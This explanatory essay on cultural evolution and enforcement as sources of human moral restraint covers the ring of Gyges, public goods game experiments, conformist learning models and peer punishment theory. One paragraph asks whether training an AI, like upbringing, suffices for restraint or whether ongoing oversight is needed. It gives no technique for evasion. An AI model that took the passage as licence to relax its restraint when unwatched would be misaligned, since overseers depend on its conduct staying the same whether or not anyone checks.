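# Cultural evolution and institutional enforcement as the source of human moral restraint

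## Whether rule-keeping is instilled or kept up by others

Moral restraint means giving up a gain because a rule forbids taking it. Examples are a diner who pays when he could slip out without paying, and a fisherman who stops at the agreed catch with room left in his boat. Most people keep most rules of this kind, and philosophers, sociologists and economists have long disagreed about why. Some attribute it to convictions and habits that parents and teachers instil early in life. Others attribute it to the neighbours, courts and employers who would make trouble for a rule-breaker. Researchers who study cultural evolution, in which a population's beliefs and practices change as people copy some individuals more than others, also ask how groups came to have such rules.

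A famous early version of the dispute appears in book II of Plato's *The Republic*, where Glaucon, a companion of Socrates, puts the sceptical case, though he says he does not believe it. In his account, people make laws as a compromise. The best outcome is to wrong others and go unpunished, and the worst is to be wronged without being able to retaliate. Since hardly anyone can secure the best, people agree neither to do wrong nor to suffer it. To show that they keep this agreement unwillingly, Glaucon tells of Gyges, a shepherd serving the king of Lydia, who found a gold ring that could make him invisible. Gyges went to court, seduced the queen, killed the king with her help and took the kingdom. Glaucon argues that a just man and an unjust man would end up behaving alike if each had such a ring.

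Glaucon predicts that anyone with the ring would use it, and he reports the common opinion that anyone who did not would be a fool. Socrates mostly answers the second claim. Pelligra's *Laws do not work when they are fearful* summarises his reply: the unjust man lives with a disordered soul even if nobody ever catches him, so a truly just man would leave the ring alone. That may be a good reason to want restraint, but it does not show how many people have it.

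Glaucon's brother Adeimantus comes closer to a causal account. He complains that parents and tutors recommend justice for the reputation, offices and marriages it brings. He thinks that if they had taught from the start that injustice is the greatest evil a soul can contain, people would not need to guard against one another, and "every one would have been his own watchman".

### The removal test

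The ring of Gyges suggests a test in which enforcement is removed, everything else is held fixed, and we see how much restraint remains and for how long. Applying the test requires knowing what counts as enforcement and what else must be held fixed.

A norm is a shared rule of conduct that people expect one another to follow and disapprove of breaking. It need not be written, and it differs from a regularity in behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do without caring whether others do it. A norm can also exist where hardly anyone visibly obeys it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving Ik hunters in Uganda hunted alone so that nobody could oblige them to share the catch. Later researchers disputed his portrait of the Ik, but if the hunters did hide, they must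 still have had a norm of sharing, because otherwise they would have had no reason to hide.

A sanction is a cost that others impose on someone for breaking a rule. It can be material, like a fine, or symbolic, like a show of disapproval; the encyclopedia article *Norms* counts rewards as sanctions too. Enforcement means that others detect and sanction rule-breaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) includes correction, disapproving body language, gossip, ostracism and physical violence, so closing a town's police station removes only part of its enforcement.

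An institution is a lasting set of rules together with the people and procedures that apply them, such as a court or a village committee that allots water. The philosopher Francesco Guala adds that the rules must be in equilibrium, meaning that each person has reason to follow them provided that the others do. If he is right, an institution consists partly of what people expect of one another. This is a problem for the removal test, because removing an institution necessarily changes those expectations too.

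Internalisation is coming to follow a norm for its own sake and not to avoid sanctions. Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, describe the internalised norm as an end in itself. This definition covers quite different states of mind. *How we learn social norms*, a review, divides norm learning into three stages, the last of which can happen in three ways. A person may adopt the norm as one of their own values, store it as what the majority does, or keep it as a default for situations where they see no alternative. All three could look the same while enforcement lasts. If it ended, people would probably keep following a norm they valued, follow a majority norm only as long as the majority did, and follow a default until they found something better.

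Glaucon saw that invisibility might not be a strict enough test. A man known to be just receives honours and rewards, so an observer cannot tell whether he acts for justice or for those. Glaucon therefore proposes a harsher trial, in which the just man has a reputation for the worst injustice until his death while the unjust man has a spotless one. But in both trials the man still knows how he has behaved, and economists such as Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole have modelled people as behaving well partly to show their future selves that they are good. No trial can undo an upbringing either, since the person who puts on the ring has already spent decades among people who punished theft.

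The effect of the ring may also depend on how many people have one. If only one shepherd can become invisible, he lives among people who still keep the law and expect others to keep it. If everyone can, each person will soon find out what the others are doing. Ending enforcement of a law is like giving everyone a ring, while a laboratory experiment with one anonymous participant is like giving a ring to one person, so a result from one case may not apply to the other.

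In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) created conditions close to those of the ring of Gyges. They asked anonymous participants to obey a pointless, unenforced rule at a cost to themselves, and more than half obeyed. But the rule asked for a wait of only twelve seconds, which is too short to show whether people obeyed out of lifelong conviction or because of past enforcement whose effect would fade. Pelligra's conclusion that Glaucon was wrong and Socrates right is therefore premature.

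### The public goods game

Economists study restraint with a small game in which every figure is known. The public goods game puts each player in a position to gain by keeping money that would do the group more good if shared. In a common version four players receive 20 tokens each and decide, all at once, how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whether or not they contributed. In the notation of *Long-lasting effects of incentives and social preference*, an experiment that ran the game for 30 rounds with fixed groups, player *i* who contributes *c*ᵢ earns

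πᵢ = 20 − *c*ᵢ + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

If all four give everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. If three give everything and one keeps everything, the pot holds 60 tokens and each player receives 0.4 × 60 = 24 from it, so the givers end with 24 each and the free-rider with 20 + 24 = 44.

Each token put in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, or 1.6 to the group. Giving a token therefore costs the giver 0.6 tokens, whatever the others do, and giving all 20 costs 12. Four purely selfish players keep everything and earn 20 each, but they would earn 32 each if they all gave everything. The game models restraint because the norm "give your share" forbids keeping tokens, which each player would gain from.

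The money is usually small. In *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, which used the same payoffs with male volunteers from a German university, a token was worth five euro cents, so the temptation to keep everything was 60 cents a round. A person who resists 60 cents might not resist a much larger gain. The game's advantage is that an experimenter can let players fine one another, withdraw that power, and measure what happens to contributions.

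### Four answers

Suppose such a group has been giving everything under a rule that fines anyone who holds back, and the experimenter then abolishes the fine. Theorists of norms have offered four kinds of explanation for where restraint comes from, and these lead to different expectations about the rounds that follow. A real group may contain people who fit different explanations.

The sociologist Talcott Parsons argued in the 1950s that upbringing instils lasting restraint. In his account, children absorb their society's common values through long contact with parents and others who matter to them, until those values become part of their personality. They then conform because breaking the rule would bring guilt or shame, and outside sanctions play no part. *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* reports that many theorists of norm psychology still speak of lifelong commitments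 of this sort, and notes that such commitments make behaviour less flexible. If Parsons was right, abolishing the fine changes nothing. The players go on earning 32 each, and if one of them defects, the other three keep giving and accept 24 each while the defector takes 44.

The evidence mostly goes against this view as a general theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social norms takes the view to predict that norms change slowly, that belief and conduct go together, and that expectations about other people make no difference. The entry then cites cases in which norms formed or collapsed quickly, sometimes among strangers, and studies of honesty, a norm people usually acquire in childhood, in which people's beliefs about honesty often did not correlate with their conduct. It still allows that Parsons may have described moral norms in a narrow sense, the ones a person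 follows unconditionally. Cristina Bicchieri, who co-wrote the entry, developed two of the rival theories below, so the assessment comes from a party to the dispute, though it relies on other people's studies.

Glaucon's sceptic holds that people restrain themselves only out of prudence under threat, an idea that economists and political scientists later made precise. In the cost-benefit models of Robert Axelrod and James Coleman, a person keeps a rule when the expected sanction outweighs the gain from breaking it. If a player gains 12 tokens by keeping everything, a fine of 24 is enough to secure giving as long as detection is more likely than not. If the fine is abolished, players should stop giving in the next round, or as soon as they believe it has gone, and they should start again just as promptly if it is restored, since their own motives have not changed.

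Prudence surely explains some rule-keeping, especially in small groups whose members know one another and can watch. It does not as easily explain why people routinely cooperate in games they know are anonymous and played only once, or why they follow norms that carry no sanctions. A defender of the view can reply that people bring habits into the laboratory from a world where someone is usually watching. But a defender who says this concedes that restraint can outlast the threat behind it, at least for a while, which is a different theory from the claim that people keep rules only out of prudence.

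Bicchieri developed a theory of that kind in the 1990s, in which others instil restraint but it fades without upkeep. People learn to cooperate in small groups that monitor their members and retaliate against cheats. They then carry the norm into new situations as a default rule, because working out a fresh strategy every time takes effort. They drop it only when it becomes clear that keeping it leaves them, on average, considerably worse off. Norms are in this sense "sluggish". Experiments going back to Muzafer Sherif in the 1930s fit this description, since group members went on following a group's norm after the experimenters had separated them from it. On this theory, contributions in the game should stay high for some rounds after the fine is removed, then sink as the givers notice what they are losing.

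Restraint can also fade without anyone changing their mind. *The whip and the Bible* (2021), an economic model of when groups punish and when they instil norms, treats internalisation as something a group invests resources in, through parents, schools and peers. Members are either "acolytes", who have internalised the norms, or "opportunists", who have not. If a group stopped investing, its existing acolytes might stay as they were, but restraint would still decline as untaught newcomers replaced them. That decline would take decades, so a 30-round experiment could not detect it, and an observer who looked only at the first few years would think Parsons was right.

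The remaining answer is that restraint is a disposition that people act on depending on what they believe about others. Bicchieri set it out in 2006, and it has become the most influential of the four among philosophers who work with game theory. On this theory, people prefer to follow a norm provided they believe both that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it and perhaps will punish them if they do not. How many is enough varies from person to person. A norm changes the game that people are playing. A selfish player would exploit a partner who cooperates, but someone who accepts the norm and expects the partner to keep it would rather cooperate too. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both stable, and expectations determine which of the two a group ends up in. In Bicchieri's example, a large band of thieves moves into an honest community. In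 time people stop expecting honesty from one another, and then they see no reason to be honest themselves.

So the outcome of the game can depend on a single player. Suppose Ann always gives, Ben gives if at least one other player gave in the previous round, Carla gives if at least two others did, and Dan gives only if all three did. When the fine is removed, each player sees three others giving, so they can keep giving and earning 32 tokens each indefinitely. If Ann is replaced by Max, who gave only because of the fine, he keeps his tokens in the first round without it while the other three give. Dan has seen only two others give, so he stops in the second round. Carla then sees only one other giver and stops in the third. Ben gives alone in that round, earning 8 tokens while the others earn 28 each, and then he stops too. By the fourth round nobody gives, although Ben, Carla and Dan would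 all have kept giving if Ann had still been in the group.

The totals alone would show a gradual decline, which is also what one would expect if restraint simply wore out. An experiment can separate the two explanations by controlling what players believe. If they learn that the fine has gone but have good evidence that everyone else still gives, conditional followers should keep giving indefinitely, while a disposition that needs sanctions to refresh it should weaken anyway. The conditional theory also suggests that bringing back the fine would not repair the damage at once, because Dan would give only out of fear until he trusted the others to give again.

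Whether rule-keeping is instilled or kept up by others matters for artificial intelligence. Developers limit an AI system chiefly by training it, that is, by adjusting it until it tends to hold back where they want it to. This resembles upbringing more than policing, because most of the work comes before the system is used. If upbringing alone were enough to make people keep their rules, there would be some reason to hope that careful training could do the same for machines. If people keep their rules only while others watch them, sanction them or visibly keep the rules themselves, training alone may not be enough for machines either, and someone would have to keep up the enforcement for as long as the systems run. But AI systems have no childhood and no neighbours whose good opinion they could lose, so the inference from people to machines needs its own argument.

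## How people learn the norms of their group

Researchers who study cultural evolution think that people learn many norms by watching and copying those around them, with less instruction from parents and teachers than the word "upbringing" suggests. They explain a group's norms in three steps: people differ in what they do, learners are choosy about whom they copy, and groups whose norms serve them well grow or are copied by other groups.

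### Copying the successful, the respected and the majority

Copying others is useful when learning alone is slow or dangerous, as with finding out which plants are poisonous. Richerson and Henrich (2012), in *Tribal Social Instincts and the Cultural Evolution of Institutions*, argue from evolutionary models that in such conditions a learner who follows a rule of thumb like "copy the most successful" can do better than one who weighs every option alone. In experiments, children and adults pay more attention to skilled, successful and respected people.

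A child who copies successful people may learn to hunt well, but can also learn to cheat. In the four-player game described earlier, a lone free-rider ends with 44 tokens while the three givers end with 24 each. A newcomer who copies whoever earned most will learn to keep everything, which works against restraint. People also copy those they respect, even in unrelated matters, as when a basketball star influences their choice of clothes. Richerson and Henrich point out that a respected person could exploit this influence by recommending something that benefits her but harms her followers. But respect can also help spread a norm that requires sacrifice, if respected people visibly follow it.

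Copying the majority can hold a norm in place whatever its merits. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson gave this habit a mathematical form in 1985. Suppose that a share *p* of a group keeps a rule, and that each newcomer watches three members at random. If all three behave alike, the newcomer does the same. If they split two to one, a learner without bias would copy any one of the three, and so would side with the majority two times in three. A conformist sides with the majority more often, with probability 2/3 + *D*/3, where *D* runs from 0 (no bias) to 1 (always the majority). Adding up the cases gives the share of rule-keepers among the newcomers:

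*p*′ = *p* + *D* × *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

The last factor is positive when more than half the group keeps the rule and negative when fewer than half do, so the more common behaviour spreads. In an example where *D* = 0.5, a learner sides with a two-to-one majority five times in six. If 60 per cent keep the rule at the start, and each round of newcomers replaces the last, the share rises to 62.4 per cent after one round, then 65.3, 68.8, 72.8 and 77.3, and reaches 96.7 per cent after ten. If 40 per cent keep it at the start, the share falls to 3.3 per cent over the same ten rounds. Two villages that start with this modest difference end up with opposite norms. Later migrants do little to reduce the difference, because they too tend to adopt what most people around them do.

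There is less evidence that people are conformists in this strict sense than that they copy the successful. Richerson and Henrich cite "a wide range of empirical findings" for copying the successful, but only "some empirical work" for conformist copying and similar ways of combining what several people do.

### Why some groups' norms spread

The formula does not depend on whether the rule does anyone any good, and neither do other things that hold norms in place, such as damage to a rule-breaker's reputation. In *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*, Chudek and Henrich accept that these processes can preserve harmful customs, such as deforming infants' skulls and a form of cannibalism that spread disease. Chudek and Henrich therefore need another explanation for why so many norms favour cooperation.

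Richerson and Henrich argue that norms spread through cultural group selection, in which groups with certain norms do better than other groups. In the four-player game, each member earns 32 tokens if everyone gives and 20 if everyone keeps their tokens. The richer group might conquer the poorer one, raise more children, attract its members as migrants or be imitated. Richerson and Henrich estimate that selection through war takes on the order of a thousand years, while borrowing and migration can work much faster and let a society combine good ideas from several neighbours. They doubt that groups often reach good norms by foresight alone, since leaders have interests of their own and people are bad at predicting the effects of social change. When groups do change a norm deliberately, they seem mostly to adopt one from a more successful group.

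However, competition between groups can spread a norm of giving only if something else already keeps free-riders rare within the giving groups. A free-rider among givers earns more than anyone does in a group where all give, so people will copy him if they imitate the richest individual they can find and not the typical member of the richest group. The historical evidence for the process is also indirect. Chudek and Henrich, who favour the theory, report that cultural differences between groups are much larger than genetic ones. This gives group selection variation to act on, but it does not show how much of any actual norm the process produced.

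A group's circumstances may affect how strict its norms become. Roos, Gelfand and colleagues (2015), in *Societal threat and cultural variation in the strength of social norms*, simulated agents who receive a base income of 30 units, play public goods games and can pay to punish free-riders. An agent's chance of reproducing rises with its income *x* as 1 − e^(−0.1*x*), so extra income matters more to poorer agents. A gain of two units raises the chance by about 0.01 at an income of 30 but by about 0.11 at an income of 5. Threats such as drought or invasion reduce the base income. In the simulations, populations under greater threat evolved stronger norms, with more agents following them and more punishing those who did not.

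### An inherited readiness and learned rules

Chudek and Henrich argue that a long history of copying also changed human genes. As useful know-how accumulated, natural selection favoured people who were good at learning from others. Members of a group then came to resemble one another, which put anyone who behaved differently at a disadvantage. Once groups also began to shun or punish rule-breakers, people did better if they learned the local rules quickly and kept them. On this theory, humans evolved a "norm psychology", a set of dispositions to look for rules, remember them, adopt them and resent breaches. They also include in it shame and guilt over one's own breaches and pride in living up to the rules.

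The theory holds that people in all societies inherit a common capacity to learn norms, but learn the norms themselves. If two newborns from distant societies were swapped, each should grow up keeping the rules of the society that raised it. Part of the inherited capacity seems to be a willingness to copy actions that have no obvious purpose. When children from diverse societies learn to use an object, they copy an adult's unnecessary steps even though they are able to leave them out. Chimpanzees in the same experiments skip those steps. Children who copy this way could adopt a rule without understanding its purpose, which matters for restraint because the benefit of a rule often goes to other people.

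Research on migrants supports the claim that the content of norms is learned. Richerson and Henrich review economists' studies that link the beliefs and habits of immigrants' descendants in the United States and Europe, from trust to violence, to their ancestors' countries of origin. Because the link persists after migration, these people are not simply adjusting to present incentives. It also fades after a few generations of assimilation, which we would not expect if it were genetic. So restraint learned in one society can persist among emigrants' descendants, but perhaps only for a few generations.

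### Economic games in different societies

If people learn their norms locally, they should behave differently in the same game depending on where they grew up. Joseph Henrich and colleagues have tested this with field experiments in small-scale societies. In one of these, the dictator game, a player divides a sum of money with an anonymous partner who has no say. A selfish player would give nothing. In results that Henrich's group published in 2006, the mean gift was 45 per cent among Americans, 34 per cent among the Shuar, who farm and hunt in Ecuador, and 26 per cent among the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania. *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) compares these results with its own. According to Richerson and Henrich, no society that researchers have examined plays such games the way purely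 selfish people would.

Chudek and Henrich report that, across societies, fairness in bargaining games increases with market integration (how much people depend on buying and selling), and willingness to punish increases with community size. In an earlier study, Henrich and colleagues ran public goods games in seven small-scale societies and linked contributions to market integration and to how much people relied on cooperation in daily life. Comparisons among so few societies cannot show whether people learn from markets to deal fairly with strangers or whether fair dealing helps markets grow.

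In a much larger comparison, *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025) had more than 50,000 people, in representative samples from 125 countries, play the same two-player game. Each person decided whether to cooperate, at a cost, with a stranger from the same country, and if both cooperated, the experimenters gave money to a climate charity. Worldwide, 69 per cent cooperated, but national rates ranged from 28 to 92 per cent and differed more between countries with more different cultures. Some of this variation may reflect attitudes to climate charities rather than to cooperation, although the rates also correlated with blood donation and vaccination.

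In a meta-analysis of more than 1,500 cooperation studies going back to 1958, Spadaro and colleagues found no significant differences between societies. But 85 per cent of the studies used students or other unrepresentative samples, 80 per cent used Western samples, and the rules of the games varied a great deal. Andre and colleagues used a single game, which is better suited to comparing countries. *Homo cooperans* (2026), which analyses 101,123 people from the same number of countries as Andre and colleagues, traces the decision to cooperate to people's beliefs about cooperation, their views of what one ought to do and their own preferences. The first two fit Bicchieri's conditional theory, while the third allows for motives that do not depend on other people.

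### How children come to follow local norms

Children treat some behaviour as wrong well before they behave like the adults around them. In an experiment by Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008), an adult taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game, and a puppet then made a move that broke the rules. The children protested or corrected the puppet more often than when it made the same move in a setting where it was not a mistake, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly. Three-year-olds can infer such a rule from a single demonstration. By five, according to *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, children also protest at breaches that would have helped them to win, so their objections do not come only from self-interest.

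People take longer to learn to follow a rule when it requires them to give something up. House and colleagues studied 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults in eight societies: city-dwellers in Berlin, La Plata, Phoenix and Pune, Wichí in Argentina, Shuar, villagers on the island of Tanna in Vanuatu, and Hadza. Each participant chose either to keep two rewards or to keep one and give the other to an absent, anonymous person of similar age. Before choosing, everyone watched a video of a local adult, who told the adult participants that both choices were acceptable. Of these adults, 54 per cent of the Americans shared, but only 20 per cent of the Shuar and 20 per cent of the Hadza did. The researchers also asked adults in seven of the societies whether a video praising sharing or one praising selfishness was more correct. Those who favoured sharing were more likely to have shared, but the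 general opinion of their society also predicted their choices after the researchers controlled for individual views.

Children's choices began to resemble those of adults from their own society at about age eight, and the resemblance became statistically reliable at nine or ten. But older children in Pune and on Tanna still shared less than adults did, perhaps because adults there disagreed about what was right. These findings come from comparing children of different ages, not from following the same children as they grew up.

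In six of the societies, House and colleagues showed children a video in which the adult called sharing right, one in which the adult called selfishness right, or a neutral one. Compared with the neutral video, the odds of sharing were about four times as high after the generous video and nearly two-thirds lower after the selfish one. Children's responses to the videos changed with age in much the same way in all six societies, as we would expect if people inherit a readiness to learn. A statistical model with one pattern of development for all six fitted the data substantially better than a model with a separate pattern for each. The children may also have been doing what an adult wanted, since an experimenter laid out the choices and the video showed an adult. House and colleagues suspect this of the youngest children in Phoenix and Berlin.

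*The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies* (Amir, Ahl and colleagues, 2026) found a similar age pattern across a wider range of behaviour. The study tested fairness, trustworthiness, forgiveness and honesty in 413 children aged 5 to 13, and found that they tended to move towards their community's norms in middle childhood. Those norms sometimes allowed unequal shares. Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development* describes how Shuar children avoided wasting sweets even if that left the shares unequal, which matched what their community thought right. It also reports that children often knew they ought to be honest before they consistently were.

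Some of what children learn persists after the teaching ends. Richerson and Henrich review experiments from the 1960s and 1970s in which children watched someone give cheerfully to charity. The children then gave more to strangers, and still did months later without seeing another example. Watching someone give worked better than being told or urged to give. Rewards also made children give, but only while the rewards lasted. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* cites a later trial in which children who had spent time with a mentor in middle childhood were still more helpful and generous than a control group two years afterwards. Those children still lived among people who approved of generosity, so the lasting effect does not show that they would have stayed generous among people who did not.

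### The case for an evolved sense of fairness

Some researchers think this account gives culture too much credit. In *A mutualistic approach to morality* (2013), Baumard, André and Sperber argue that the sense of fairness evolved because people choose whom to cooperate with. Suppose two hunters can catch ten kilos of meat together, and each could easily find an equally good partner. A hunter who demands seven kilos loses his partner, and one who accepts three does worse than he could elsewhere. Over many generations this favours people who sincerely share costs and benefits evenly, since others avoid a partner who is fair only when someone is looking. On this view, culture still affects who counts as a partner and who has earned what. People in different societies may share the same sense of fairness but give different amounts in an experiment because they understand an unfamiliar game differently.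 Roberts (2013), in *Competitive morality*, accepts that partner choice matters but argues that mutual benefit explains only part of morality. He thinks people also compete to look like desirable partners, which could make them more generous than fairness requires.

Differences between societies do not settle the dispute, because both theories allow for them. Mutualists have more trouble explaining norms unrelated to cooperation, such as food taboos and rules of dress. These can burden people without benefiting a partner, yet groups enforce them much as they enforce sharing. It is also hard for mutualists to explain why children in the study by House and colleagues shared less after watching the selfish video, in which an adult called selfishness right. A mutualist could reply that the children learned from the video what a partner would expect in this odd situation, but then the sense of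 fairness would depend so much on local opinion that the two theories would differ little. Very young children do not seem especially fair either. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a critical review, finds "marked selfishness in early childhood", with children in several studies sharing less than some apes do. However, an evolved disposition need not appear at birth.

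Other findings suggest that people learn some rules more easily than others. Marco Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012) found that three-year-olds objected to harm whoever caused it, but objected to a breach of a game's rules only when a member of their own group committed it. In the study by Amir and colleagues, children and adults in all five societies agreed that people should forgive accidents. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020), an experiment with 603 children in six societies, found that norms that called for punishing selfishness generally had more influence than norms that called for punishing generosity. These results support the mutualists' claim that some moral content comes before local teaching. They do not show where that content came from, because Chudek and Henrich also expect genes to have adapted to life among cooperative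 norms, which would produce the same bias.

### What learning leaves unexplained about costly rules

Learning accounts well for which rules people know, why neighbouring groups can have opposite ones, and why a child of ten behaves more like the local adults than a child of five does. It also explains some willingness to pay. But the sacrifices in these experiments were small, often a sweet or a sticker, and the formula for conformist copying left out the cost of keeping the rule. If rule-breakers visibly do better, learners who copy the successful will be drawn to them. Let *s* stand for the strength of that pull. The change in the share of rule-keepers from one round to the next is then roughly

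*p*(1 − *p*) × [*D*(2*p* − 1) − *s*].

With *D* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2, the term in square brackets is positive, and obedience spreads, only when more than 70 per cent of the group keeps the rule. The village that began at 60 per cent reached almost complete obedience when breaking the rule brought no gain, but now it loses the rule altogether. If *s* is larger than *D*, obedience declines even from 95 per cent, because the gain from breaking the rule outweighs the pull of the majority, however large the majority is. Chudek and Henrich concede that conformist copying may be too weak to sustain cooperation by itself. They suggest that it could sustain a practice that demands less of people, such as punishing those who fail to punish free-riders, and that this could make free-riding a disadvantage.

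## Punishment and reputation among peers

When the tendency to copy the majority is too weak to sustain a rule that burdens those who follow it, its followers need a way to make breaking it less rewarding. In a group without police or courts, they can fine, beat, mock or shun offenders themselves. Whether they do depends partly on how much they lose by punishing.

### The price of removing a gain

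In the four-player game, a free-rider earns 12 tokens more than he would by giving. Suppose that after each round the players see what everyone gave and can pay to reduce one another's earnings, and that each token spent this way takes three from the target. To make free-riding unprofitable, the three givers must each spend more than 12 ÷ 9 = 1.33 tokens. If each spends two, the free-rider loses 18 and ends with 26 instead of 44, less than the 32 he would have earned by giving. A giver acting alone would have to spend more than four.

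The effect of punishment depends heavily on how many tokens the target loses for each token the punisher spends. If the target lost only one, the three givers would each have to spend more than four. In experiments that varied this rate in groups of three, contributions held up only when punishing cost the punisher little and the target a lot.

Punishment also destroys money. When three givers spend two tokens each and the free-rider loses 18, the group is 24 tokens poorer. If he gives from then on, the group earns 12 more tokens a round than if he kept free-riding, so it makes up the loss in two rounds, provided it stays together that long.

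For this reason a purely selfish player would not punish anyone in the last round, because no later round remains in which the offender's reform could repay the cost. If everyone is selfish and knows that the others are, nobody expects to be punished in the last round, so nobody gives. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Standard economic theory therefore predicts that the power to punish will not change how much people give.

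### Adding and removing the power to punish

The economists Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested this prediction with 112 students. Each student played ten rounds of the four-player game with the power to punish and ten without, in an order that varied between sessions. The fine differed slightly from the one above. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for the round by a tenth. One point cost the punisher one token, but ten points given to the same person cost 30. If three givers each assigned one point to a lone free-rider, his earnings would fall from 44 tokens to 30.8.

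In some sessions the same four people stayed together. In others the experimenters reshuffled up to 24 people into new groups every round, so a punisher had almost no chance of meeting the offender again and benefiting from their improved behavior. Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were as follows.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
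| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In fixed groups, 82.5 per cent of players gave everything in the last round with punishment, while 53 per cent of the same people gave nothing in the last round without it. The two economists later ran a version in which no two players met twice and each token spent on punishment took three from the player punished. Cooperation again flourished when players could punish and broke down when they could not.

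These sessions come close to testing what happens when punishment is removed. In two of the reshuffled sessions, contributions stayed at around 12 tokens while fines were possible. After the tenth round, the experimenters announced a new ten-round game without fines. Contributions dropped at once, kept falling until the eighth round, and levelled off a little below two tokens. When the experimenters ran the conditions in the opposite order, contributions jumped in the first round with punishment, before anyone had paid a fine.

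The immediate changes in both directions suggest that many players were responding to the threat, as Glaucon's sceptic would expect. But if every player had been purely prudent, all giving would have stopped in the first round without fines. The slower decline afterwards fits the conditional theory better, since people who give when others give would stop one after another as they saw the total shrink. Nothing in the results suggests that ten rounds of almost universal giving left a lasting habit. However, ten rounds take less than an hour, so they are weak evidence about the effects of twenty years of upbringing.

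The students did bring some restraint with them. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 public goods experiments without punishment, in which people initially gave between 40 and 60 per cent of their tokens on average. By the final round, 73 per cent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing. Wherever they had acquired their willingness to give, most lost it after a few rounds with free-riders they could not punish.

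People in these experiments also paid to punish when they could not expect to gain by it. In the fixed groups, a player who gave between 14 and 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which cost him about two-thirds of his earnings for the round. Players who gave more than the others' average received far fewer. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger, because cooperators reported strong negative emotions towards free-riders, which were stronger the less the free-rider had given. So even where outside pressure restrains potential free-riders, the people applying it act on a motive of their own. A full account of peer enforcement has to explain why people have this motive.

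### Leaving the punishing to others

Punishers do worse than rule-keepers who let others do the punishing. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla give everything and Max gives nothing. Ann and Ben each spend three tokens on fining Max, who loses 18, and Carla spends nothing. Ann and Ben end the round with 21 tokens and Carla with 24. If Max then starts to give, Carla earns eight more tokens per round, just as Ann and Ben do. Carla is a second-order free-rider, someone who keeps the rule but leaves the cost of punishing to others. A newcomer who copies the most successful rule-keeper will copy Carla, and once everyone acts like her, nobody will fine Max for giving nothing.

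Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, found two ways punishment could nonetheless last. In the first, a punisher gains more from the cooperation he enforces than he loses by enforcing it, even if he has to coerce everyone else by himself. Punishers then survive alongside people who cooperate only under threat. But Henrich and Boyd (2001), summarising this result, note that punishers can never become more than modestly common, because cooperators who do not punish exploit them. It is also hard for a punisher to gain more than he loses in a large group, where he would have to coerce many others.

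The second way relies on what Boyd and Richerson call moralistic strategies. Moralists keep the rule, punish those who break it, and punish those who fail to punish. Carla saved three tokens by not punishing, but Ann and Ben could together take six from her by spending one each. If the penalty is large enough and nearly everyone is a moralist, nobody gains by doing what Carla did, however large the group.

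The argument applies whatever the rule requires. A group of moralists could enforce a ban on blue hats, or a custom that harms everyone who follows it, which is why the title includes "or anything else". The result therefore explains how a rule can persist even if it puts those who follow it at a disadvantage, but not why so many rules benefit the group or how moralists became common. A single moralist among free-riders has to punish everybody, is worse off for it, and changes little.

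Henrich and Boyd add conformist copying, which may be too weak to sustain giving itself. But the payoff from shirking shrinks at each higher level of punishment. Someone who stops giving gains 12 tokens in every round. Someone who gives but stops punishing gains only when there is an offender to punish, and someone who punishes offenders but not those who fail to punish them gains even less often. In the earlier formula, with *D* = 0.5, if *s*, the pull of the larger payoff, is cut to 0.02, a practice can spread once 52 per cent of the group follow it, rather than 70 per cent. A weak tendency to copy the majority can therefore stabilise punishment at some higher level, and that punishment then stabilises giving. Like the moralistic solution, this works for harmful rules as well as useful ones.

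In *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) use competition between groups to explain why useful rules are common. In their model, punishment keeps free-riders rare within the giving groups, and punishing then costs much less than giving. Giving costs 12 tokens every round, but punishing costs nothing when everyone gives. If someone free-rides in one round out of fifty and each punisher then spends two tokens, punishing costs an average of 0.04 tokens a round. Punishers still lose out to people in their own group who give but don't punish, though so slowly that even occasional victories of cooperative groups over uncooperative ones can make up for it.

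The model requires that groups differ and compete, and that people move between them slowly enough for the differences to last. In simulations, punishment allowed cooperation to survive in much larger groups than giving alone could. The model is less convincing if free-riding is common, since punishers then lose a lot by punishing and the asymmetry between punishing and giving disappears. It also assumes that each punisher acts alone and automatically whenever someone defects.

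Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, dropped that assumption. In their model, groups of 18 meet for about 25 rounds on average. Before the first round, punishers pay to signal that they are willing to punish. They then act only if enough others have signalled too, and otherwise they save themselves the trouble. Cooperating costs a member *c* and produces a benefit *b*, which all 18 share equally. When *m* punishers act together against one offender, each pays

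*k* / *m*²,

where *k* is the cost of punishing alone. Four punishers therefore pay a sixteenth of *k* each and a quarter of *k* between them, because a man who faces four opponents is less likely to fight back than a man who faces one.

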